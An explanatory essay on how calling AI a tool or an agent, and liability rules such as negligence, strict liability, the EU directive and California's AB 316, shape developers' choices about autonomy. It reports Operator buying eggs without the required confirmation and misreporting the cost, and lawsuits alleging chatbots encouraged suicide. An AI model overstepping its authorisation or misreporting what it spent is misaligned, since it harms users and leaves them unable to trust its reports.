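# How framing AI as a tool or an agent shapes developers' choices about autonomy

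## What it means to call an AI system a tool or an agent

AI companies mainly describe their products as tools or as agents. Tool framing presents an AI system as an instrument that a person uses to act, while agent framing presents the same system as something that decides for itself and acts towards a goal. The wording can influence who pays and who takes the blame when something goes wrong, so it may also influence how much a developer, the company that builds the model or the product, lets the system do without asking anyone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used AI products, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

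*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, illustrates both descriptions. Fowler asked Operator, a web-browsing product from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, which held his credit card details, and later walked away from the computer. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68. OpenAI had designed the product to show the user a confirmation prompt before any purchase, but none appeared. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

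The facts of Fowler's case are the same in tool language and agent language, but they raise different questions. In tool language, Fowler left a browser program running unattended on accounts that held his card details, and it completed a checkout because its confirmation step failed. The natural questions are whether he was careless and whether the product was faulty. In agent language, he sent an assistant to compare prices and it spent his money without permission, so the questions become what he had authorised and who is responsible for an assistant that oversteps. Fowler himself used both, calling Operator a "tool" in his first sentence and writing a few lines later that it "went rogue".

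Calling an AI system a tool or an agent doesn't settle who pays when it buys the wrong thing. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) explains that under UK law, a shopper usually consents to a payment by authenticating it with a PIN or fingerprint, even if software filled the basket. If the payment provider skipped a required check, it generally has to refund the money. Strict liability rules often don't cover developers, and Coyle expects users and payment providers to bear the losses. Shops could lose money too. A man quoted in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) said that if his agent bought a blazer he didn't want from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund. CBS News reported that American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges that result from agent error. The loss may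 therefore fall on the shopper, the shop or the card company before it falls on the developer.

### Three senses of "agent"

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent broadly, as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and computer scientists have long applied the word to web crawlers and automated trading systems. Researchers who write about the newer products usually use a narrower definition. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, says that a user gives a tool an action to perform but gives an agent a goal, and the agent then picks the means. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if, among other things, it could reliably make three or more calls to outside software on its own and could change things on a computer as well as read them. Their footnote explains that words like "choose"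 are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention.

In everyday speech, an agent is someone who handles your affairs, such as a travel agent, or more loosely anyone who does things on purpose. Calling something an agent therefore leads people to expect that it is on their side or that it deserves the blame for what it does. Vendors draw on these expectations. OpenAI has presented Operator as a step towards a "super-competent colleague". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites this phrase but describes the product as fundamentally software.

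The legal sense of "agent" is the narrowest. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. A legal agent can sign contracts that bind the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Since no principal can spell out everything, the agent also has implied authority to do what a reasonable person would take the instruction to cover. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by morning and chooses the most expensive courier, which the assistant probably had authority to do. If Fowler had sent a human assistant to find cheap eggs, the assistant would have had a much weaker case for buying expensive ones and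 could have owed Fowler the difference.

No AI system has the legal status of an agent today. The *Restatement* describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which treats them as tools. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls this the apparent consensus but points out that the passage opens with the words "at present", and that scholars have argued both sides for decades. Some note that agency law already covers agents who use discretion and depart from instructions, while others reply that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency. Cheong and colleagues side with the sceptics. They argue that the company that trains a model, the business that builds a product on it and the user who types a request all steer the result, so there is no single principal to be loyal to. They also argue that the threat of a lawsuit cannot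 discipline software that has no assets and no reputation.

Granting the status would not obviously make developers pay, either. The user would be the principal, and authorised purchases would bind the user. For unauthorised purchases, the agent would be liable first, but it has no money. Desai and Riedl worry about this kind of gap, and one deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own service, has already tried to exploit it. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. To avoid paying, the airline used agent language before a Canadian tribunal, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

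### Five levels of autonomy

How much a system does on its own is separate from what people call it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "autonomy" to mean how far a developer has designed an agent to work without involving its user, and they grade it in five levels by the user's remaining role. Engineers have long used such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to rate companies' in-house agents, mentions a ten-level scale for undersea remote control and the levels of driving automation.

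| Level and user's role | Who does the work | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and acts; the system helps on request | Full control of the workflow; suggestions wait for approval |
| 2. Collaborator | User and system divide the plan and the tasks | The user can edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | The system plans and acts, and asks for preferences and expertise | The user can comment, pause the work and request changes |
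| 4. Approver | The system works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential action | The user supplies passwords and signs off |
| 5. Observer | The system does everything | The user can read the activity log and press an off-switch |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate all five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user searches, reads and analyses the data, while the system offers search queries, summaries and code completions. At level 3, the system drafts a research plan, revises it after the user objects, and checks its references with the user as it goes. At level 4, it shows the plan without inviting comment and interrupts the user only for things like a login or the format of the final report. At level 5, the user types the request and gets a finished report with figures.

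The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout, and only the design changes. This illustrates the authors' main claim that autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. A simple program whose only tool is a calculator, running unsupervised in the background, has much more autonomy than a very capable system that has to consult its user before each step.

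Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also lists scales that grade autonomy by task performance or by the role of the AI, and on one of these, systems reach higher levels as their capability grows. This view has some merit. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose measuring autonomy by starting a system with no human help and adding help until it succeeds, and a system that keeps failing unaided is hard to sell at level 5. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy a developer can offer, but the developer chooses the level within that limit. As models improve, the limit rises and the developer has more levels to choose from. Without that choice, calling a system a tool or an agent could affect little beyond its marketing.

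Operator shows how a product's actual level of autonomy can differ from the level its developer chose. For purchases, OpenAI had picked something like level 4, with the user as approver, but when Operator bought the eggs it behaved as if it were at level 5. (The product's name is confusing here, because on this scale "operator" is the human's role at the lowest level.) Level 4 depends on the software recognising which actions are consequential and on users still reading what they approve. The paper that defines the scale lists both as open problems.

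### The quarrel over the right word

The historian Yuval Harari told a television interviewer that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues the opposite in *AI is not an agent*, an essay on the institute's site. Margaryan finds three framings in public debate, AI as competitor, as collaborator and as tool, and accepts only the last. Margaryan uses a demanding definition of agency, under which an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. Margaryan also raises a political concern that when people talk as if agency had passed to machines, power has really gone to those who design and control them. Desai and Riedl raise a similar legal concern that the habit of speaking about software as a person will lead to legal personhood for software and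 a liability shield for the people behind it.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had taken on the general form of this objection two years earlier. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with four marks:

- the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- it behaves as if built to achieve a particular objective;
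- it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

A search engine scores low on these when someone uses it to prepare a literature review, since the user types each query and picks each paper. A system scores higher if it takes the topic and returns the review. These scores don't depend on whether the system is conscious or has moral standing.

Chan and colleagues use the term "agency" to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. People are still responsible for those systems, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee, who is also an agent, harms someone. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who rule out machine agency by definition will not notice when they are handing over their own agency to machines. Kolt similarly calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors" and argues for rules that divide liability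 among those who design, operate and use them.

Margaryan and Chan and colleagues can both be right about the facts. Margaryan uses something close to the everyday sense of "agent", while Chan and colleagues use a technical one, and a system can meet the technical definition without meeting the everyday one. Both want the people responsible for the system to be held accountable for it. Their real disagreement is about how listeners understand the word. Researchers can stipulate that "agentic" implies nothing about blame, but they can't control how a customer or a juror understands it, and finding that out requires experiments on wording.

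The essay in defence of "tool" overlooks a problem with its own position. Calling an AI system a tool keeps blame off the machine but leaves open which human is responsible, and the nearest human is usually the user. A hammer manufacturer, for example, doesn't pay when a user hits their thumb. Tool framing can therefore protect a developer at least as well as agent framing can, and with less embarrassment than Air Canada suffered. Whether it does depends on the legal and commercial rules attached to the label.

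### A model of the developer's choice

A simple model makes that dependence easier to follow. Suppose a developer can choose among several autonomy levels. Call the level *a*. The developer picks the one with the highest value of

V(a) − s(a) · L(a)

V is the revenue the product earns at that level. L is the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible accident's cost multiplied by its probability. The liability share s is the fraction of that harm the developer bears. Framing affects s, and it could also affect V if one description sells better than the other. The formula is an assumption about how a profit-seeking company behaves, not evidence of what any real company intended.

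The numbers below are invented. The developer can build a system that asks the user to confirm every action, only the consequential actions, or none. Systems with more autonomy earn more but also break more things.

| Invented example | V | L | Net, s = 1 throughout | Net, s = 0.1 throughout | Net, s = 0.1 only where every action is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action confirmed | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9.8 | **9.8** |
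| Consequential actions confirmed | 14 | 5 | **9** | 13.5 | 9 |
| No action confirmed | 16 | 12 | 4 | **14.8** | 4 |

A developer that bears all the harm chooses the middle level. Dropping every confirmation would add 2 to revenue but 7 to harm.

Suppose the developer can avoid liability for nine tenths of the harm, at any level of autonomy, by describing the product as a tool. It then bears only 0.7 of the extra 7 in harm, so it chooses the most autonomous system. With these numbers, the developer switches to that system once its share of liability falls below two sevenths, or about 29%. The first prediction is therefore that a tool label that costs the developer nothing encourages autonomy, even though the label implies that the user does everything.

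In the last column, the user must really confirm every action before courts or regulators accept that the user is the one who acts. A developer who sells more autonomy than that bears the full harm. The most cautious system now nets the most, at 9.8 against 9 for the middle one. So the second prediction, opposite to the first, is that a tool label restrains autonomy when developers must keep users in control to earn it. The label must also reduce the developer's share of the harm enough. If it only cut the share to 0.6, the cautious system would net 8.8 and the middle one would again net the most.

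Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles, predicts that liability rules could lead developers to limit autonomy. If the law held the most autonomous agents to a higher standard of care, developers might prefer designs with explicit control points, such as user approval for financial transactions. If the law ignored differences in autonomy, they would have little incentive to build such controls. The brief acknowledges that there is little evidence for this. Self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when it was published, so nobody could check whether the liability rules had worked. Its five levels of autonomy don't match those of Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

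The restraining version is not always better. If revenue roughly measures what the product is worth to its buyers, then revenue minus the whole harm is 9 at the middle level, 8 with every action confirmed and 4 with none. Compared with the best outcome, the free label loses 5 points and the strict label loses 1. A rule that also gave the discount to systems whose users confirm only consequential actions would lose nothing, because the developer would compare 9.8, 13.5 and 4 and pick the middle level. Where a rule draws the line therefore matters as much as whether it draws one. Interface adds an effect that the model leaves out: users who expect to pay for nothing may deploy agents carelessly, which would raise L.

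There is also a serious objection to the first prediction. Users will pay less for the product if they know that the remaining harm will fall on them. Let V be the price they would pay if they expected no losses, and suppose that they bear the fraction 1 − s of the losses and foresee it perfectly. The price drops by (1 − s)L and the developer still pays sL, so the developer nets V − L whatever its share of liability. The most autonomous system again nets 4, and the middle one nets the most. On this reasoning, a clause in the terms of service that shifts losses to the user gains the developer nothing, because the price falls by as much as the developer saves.

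That works only as far as users can foresee the losses. Fowler did not expect a purchase at all, and buyers who look into the risks will find little information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 products had safety evaluations specific to the agent. The American Express promise suggests that at least one company thinks shoppers worry enough about agent errors that protection will attract them. However, American Express is a card company, and its offer does not change the developer's share.

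Third parties buy nothing from the developer, so they cannot push down its price as users can. A third party is someone harmed by a system who is not its developer, deployer or user and who agreed to no terms, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages. The invented example can include third parties who suffer the same proportion of the harm at every level. If the liability share is 0.1 at every level and users foresee their own losses perfectly, the developer's best choice is again the system that never asks once third parties suffer more than about four fifths of the harm.

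## Product liability and the design choices it rewards

People injured by an AI product they never bought can't lower its price, but they can sue its developer. Under tort law, the branch of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injuries, a court decides how much of the loss the developer must bear. Tort rules differ in what the injured person must prove, which affects which safeguards are worth building and which warnings are worth writing.

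An invented case can illustrate them. A landlord tells an AI agent to cut the heating bill of an apartment building. One January night the agent switches the heating off, and a tenant ends up in hospital with hypothermia. The tenant, a third party, sues the developer. (Fowler's eggs would make a poor example, because US courts rarely allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.)

### The rules applied to one agent

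To win in negligence, the tenant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Some courts judge what is unreasonable with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if

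B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a confirmation prompt before any heating shutdown costs $3 per building per year, including lost sales, and cuts the yearly chance of a serious injury from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. If such an injury costs $500,000, the prompt prevents $40 of expected harm per building per year, so leaving it out is negligent. If the prompt cost $60, leaving it out would be reasonable.

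With the prompt in place, $10 of expected harm remains, and a developer that has taken reasonable care pays none of it. Spending $3 on the prompt therefore removes $50 of expected liability. This rule is similar to the one in the earlier invented example, which gave developers a discount once users confirmed the consequential actions and so led them to the best level of autonomy. It depends on courts working out which precautions were worth taking, and they will often have little accident data for new software.

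Under strict liability, the tenant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Customers of an AI agent usually all get the same software, so the dispute will nearly always be about a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. US courts use two tests for design defects.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. The developer's own description strongly affects what consumers expect. Someone who buys software that suggests thermostat settings expects to check them, while someone who buys an agent that "runs your building while you sleep" expects it to keep temperatures safe without supervision. Agent framing therefore raises the standard that the product has to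 meet, and a modest description is an easy way for developers to reduce their liability risk.

Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs a design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the company could feasibly have built. The tenant's lawyers would probably propose a minimum temperature that the agent cannot override. That would cost little and preserve most of the savings, so a developer would struggle to defend leaving it out. In California a claimant can use either test, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, so strict liability for design in those states is not much stricter than negligence.

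A company can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about and that users wouldn't notice themselves. This rule encourages companies to add written warnings. A line telling landlords that the agent may switch the heating off completely costs almost nothing to add, but the tenant never sees it. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law takes the position that a warning does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

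Suppose the landlord had turned off the confirmation prompts. In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that offers a "don't ask me again" button would struggle to argue that pressing it was extraordinary. The misuse rule therefore gives developers more reason to enforce limits in the software, such as blocking heating shutoffs in occupied homes, than to forbid the same thing in the manual.

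Foreseeable carelessness by the user can still save the developer money, because juries can divide the fault. Suppose the tenant has $200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $300,000 in pain and suffering, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the landlord and 40% on the developer. If the landlord has no money, California law can make the developer pay all of the $200,000 but only 40% of the $300,000, for a total of $320,000, or 64% of the loss. If the landlord pays its full share, the developer pays 40%. A log of who approved what can shift fault toward the landlord if the landlord ignored three alerts, or toward the developer if the agent never sent one.

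### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Strict liability applies to products, and developers have argued that they supply a service. The best-known test of that argument is the lawsuit Megan Garcia filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024 against the chatbot company Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. She alleged that the app had several defects, including that it did not verify users' ages, did not let users filter out indecent content and made its characters seem human.

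Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service, not a product, and that Garcia was really complaining about words, which the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is such a defect, but the content of a character's message may not be. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, and dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

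A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the claimant's allegations as true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. Her decision as a trial judge does not bind other courts, and neither a jury nor an appeal court considered her reasoning, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. *Garcia* does not fully support the claim in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that courts are treating chatbots as products and not as speech, although it is the case most often cited for that claim.

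Conway's distinction is probably bad for developers of agents. When a chatbot harms someone through conversation, its developer can argue that the harm came from ideas. The heating agent sends a command to a boiler without having to persuade anyone, and its missing minimum temperature is a feature of the software, much like the missing age check.

*Garcia* also shows a drawback of tool framing for developers. A tool sounds like a product, and sellers of products face strict liability for defects. A company that says it supplies a service uses language closer to that of assistants and agents. A developer that wants both to blame the user and to avoid product liability therefore has to describe its system as a tool for the first purpose and as something else for the second. It can do this, since lawyers routinely argue in the alternative, but a claimant can show the jury both descriptions.

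Some evidence suggests that the litigation affected design. In the autumn of 2025, while the case was still running, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This change was much more drastic than a new warning, and it addressed a central complaint in the lawsuit. However, the company attributed the change to questions from regulators and recent news reports, so the effect of the lawsuit alone is uncertain.

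### Blaming the user in the OpenAI cases

OpenAI has argued user fault more openly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and that OpenAI had designed it to encourage dependence. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed it at least partly to misuse and to unauthorised, unintended and unforeseeable use. It pointed to terms of service that required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited both use for self-harm and bypassing safety measures. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

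This defence uses tool framing, since it presents the user as the one who acted. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product as it was built to be used. Under the misuse rule, the two sides disagree about whether his use was foreseeable. OpenAI's own rules make its position harder to defend, because a company that bans discussing self-harm has plainly foreseen that some users will do it. Even if breaking the terms doesn't defeat the claim, it could still count as fault by the user and reduce what the company pays.

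OpenAI has made a different argument in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. Here OpenAI blames the user, but the victims are third parties who never accepted its terms of service, so it cannot argue that they violated them.

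On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a claim by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. They say it was effectively practising medicine without a licence. This describes ChatGPT as a professional who gave bad treatment, so claimants use agent language too when it helps them.

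All these cases concern conversation. The user-fault defence should weaken as autonomy rises, because the user does less that the developer can blame. The landlord in the invented case gave an ordinary instruction and went to bed. If courts agree, a developer that relies on blaming users has a reason to keep them involved, which is the restraining effect that the earlier model predicts. But a developer could also use the defence by adding a prompt that nobody reads, which would record the user's approval without making anyone safer.

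### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), which took effect at the start of 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Developers of highly autonomous systems might otherwise prefer that defense.

The legislature acted before the defence had become much of a threat. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that no defendant had used it successfully, and cited the Air Canada case as a failed attempt. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which sponsored the bill, added an example from a developer in its *Request for Signature* (2025). When a researcher complained that a chatbot had urged suicide, its maker, Glimpse AI, declined to act, saying that moderation would be "censorship" of its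 "AI's language and thoughts". This is an advocate's account, but it is one of the few reported cases of a company using agent framing to justify leaving out a safeguard.

Two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, telling the Assembly that it was premature and would stifle innovation. TechNet also feared that it would impose strict liability for any harm that someone associated with AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill removed one theoretical defence and did not change the grounds for liability, and described AI systems as "tools used by human beings". The committee's tool framing places responsibility on companies, whereas OpenAI's in the Raine case shifts it to the user.

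By June 2025 the opponents had a narrower objection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim of stopping companies from blaming autonomous AI, but were concerned that courts might also exclude evidence about causation, the foreseeability of the harm and the comparative fault of others. The final statute lets defendants present all three kinds of evidence.

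The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that Senate amendments had removed the opposition and that the legislature had then passed the bill unanimously. Its letter does not describe the amendments, but the match between the objection and the final text suggests that the industry wanted the defences the bill preserved. If so, the trade groups gave up the defence that the AI acted autonomously but fought to keep the defence that the user was at fault, which is useful evidence of motive. They gave up little, however, since nobody had won with the autonomy defence, and a trade group's position may not match that of every developer it represents.

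In the heating case, the statute would stop the developer from defending itself in a California court merely by framing the system as an agent that had acted autonomously. The developer could still argue, as it could before the statute, that the landlord was careless to give the agent control of an occupied building in January. In the earlier example, that argument could save the developer up to $300,000 of a $500,000 loss.

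Developers may also revive the agent argument as a claim about foreseeability. The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis that expected defendants to say their AI had acted unforeseeably. The bill was meant to block that claim, but its final text lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability. A developer might therefore argue that no reasonable engineer could have predicted a complete shutdown of the heating, which sounds much like blaming the AI. Courts will have to decide where the permitted argument ends, and California's suit against OpenAI over a break-in by the company's own agents could give them an early chance to do so.

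### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company, because a directive binds governments.

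The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts judge the product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of how the company presented it, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after sale. They can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply safety updates. The directive does not treat information as such as a product, a boundary similar to the one in *Garcia*.

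Developers gain less from blaming the user under these rules. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract. A court can reduce the damages if the injured person was at fault, but not because someone else contributed to the harm. The landlord's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed the tenant, though the developer could then try to recover some of the money from the landlord. In the California example, the same carelessness could reduce what the developer owed by up to 60% of the loss. A developer that sells the same agent in both places has more reason to build in the minimum temperature for its European customers.

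The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for professional purposes. A business whose database an agent deleted, or a shopper who received the wrong eggs, would have to rely on a contract or other national law. These are among the most likely accidents with today's agents, so the directive will probably do more for the safety of agents that control heating or give medical advice than for those that write code or buy groceries.

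### Bills that would raise or lower the developer's share

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also classify AI systems as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Like the directive, it would prevent developers from avoiding product liability by arguing that their AI is a service, and it would make leaving out a feasible safeguard more expensive.

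Other proposals would reduce the developer's share of liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model, including its known limitations. The professional would remain responsible for the work. The bill would write tool framing into law and reward developers mainly for documentation. A developer could publish the same documents for a cautious system and a highly autonomous one, so the immunity resembles the case in the earlier model where the tool label requires no design changes, which encourages autonomy.

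According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would give an AI system a presumption against liability if it was certified by a private body designated by the state's Attorney General. An injured person could try to rebut that presumption. The effect on autonomy would depend on the certifier's standards. If the certifier required confirmation before dangerous actions, the bill would reward that design. If it mostly checked paperwork, or competed for business by being lenient, developers would get the same protection for doing very little.

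### What Anthropic tells investors

Companies rarely explain publicly how liability affects their designs, but those that sell shares must tell investors about their legal risks. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, 2026) described a prospectus that Reuters saw in September, before the public filing. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of its agents, which can have deep access to customers' systems and run autonomously for days. Anthropic linked these autonomous capabilities to a greater potential for harm.

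The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists legal questions that Anthropic considered unsettled, including whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, whether AI systems count as online platforms, and when an agent's actions bind the person or organisation that deployed it. Anthropic said that some actions, such as deleting data or making financial transactions, may be hard to reverse. It also warned that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate".

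Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors and quotes a passage about systems that take consequential actions "with less human oversight". The filing warns that such systems could cause harm independently and at scale. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so these move liability towards Anthropic, whatever they cover.

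These disclosures are good evidence that a leading developer connects autonomy with legal exposure, but much weaker evidence that this exposure shapes its designs. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a risk, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to list risks generously. In the reported passages, Anthropic did not attribute any limit on an agent to fear of lawsuits, and it was selling agents that run for days while it warned about them. Expected revenue may outweigh expected liability, as it does in the earlier model at the highest level of autonomy when the developer's share is small.

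The filing also shows how the description changes with the audience. Anthropic uses agent framing with investors, describing systems that could act independently of any human, and understating the danger in a filing would be legally risky. A claimant could later quote the same passages to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The Free Press Journal reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea of agents that "break loose". He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, but also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody expected.

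### Do safeguards increase exposure?

Some lawyers might advise a developer to build fewer safeguards, because a company that monitors its users learns about dangers, and one that can stop an action has shown that it was in control. A developer without these safeguards could say that it neither knew of the danger nor could have intervened, much as OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case. If they are right, liability could make AI systems less safe.

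The objection has some support. The Raine family's complaint alleged that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations. US courts can also hold a company liable if it takes on a protective task, does it carelessly and leaves people worse off because they relied on it. Safety fixes made after an accident can also be used against a developer in some courts. Federal courts generally don't let claimants use such fixes to prove that the earlier design was defective, but the California Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. If a developer adds a minimum temperature after the tenant's accident, a claimant in a California court might therefore present the fix as proof that it was feasible all along.

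In a related argument, VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to press executives to tone down public warnings about AI, because honest warnings are evidence that harm was foreseeable. They also give the opposing view, that a record of speaking openly and working to reduce harm could help a developer in court. Their argument is about public statements, though, and a company can stop talking about a danger without removing any safeguard from its product.

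For most safeguards, the objection overlooks the liability a developer faces without them. Under the risk-utility test, the lack of a minimum temperature is itself the defect, and competitors' use of one proves that it was feasible. Ignorance of the risk is also a weak defense, because courts consider what the company should have known as well as what it did know. A limit that stops the shutdown also prevents the injury that would give someone grounds to sue.

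The objection is strongest for systems that detect danger and do nothing about it. If a monitor detects that an apartment is freezing and sends the alert to an inbox nobody reads, the tenant's lawyers have a record of what the developer knew. The developer can either connect the monitor to something that turns the heating back on or remove the monitor. Product liability rewards connecting it as long as claimants can prove the defect without the developer's records. Where they can't, removing the monitor may be cheaper. The European presumption about undisclosed evidence doesn't fully solve this, because it applies only to evidence a company has, not to logs it never kept.

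## Platform immunity and the "neutral tool" defence

Product liability determines how much a developer pays once a claimant has proved a case. Platform immunity can end the case much earlier, because it protects an online service from liability for content that other people supply. In the US, this immunity comes mainly from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, when online services mostly carried their users' messages. A developer that qualifies is not liable for the claims the immunity covers.

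### The rule and the roommate website

Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Courts have drawn three conditions from this wording. A defendant is immune if:

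1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information;
3. someone else provided that information.

The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

Online AI products easily meet the first condition. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a model running offline on someone's own device might not, but that its developer could probably make it qualify by letting it check the time over the internet. The third condition is harder for AI products to meet because of the words "in part". A developer and a user can both be responsible for the same content, so the user's involvement doesn't by itself make the developer immune.

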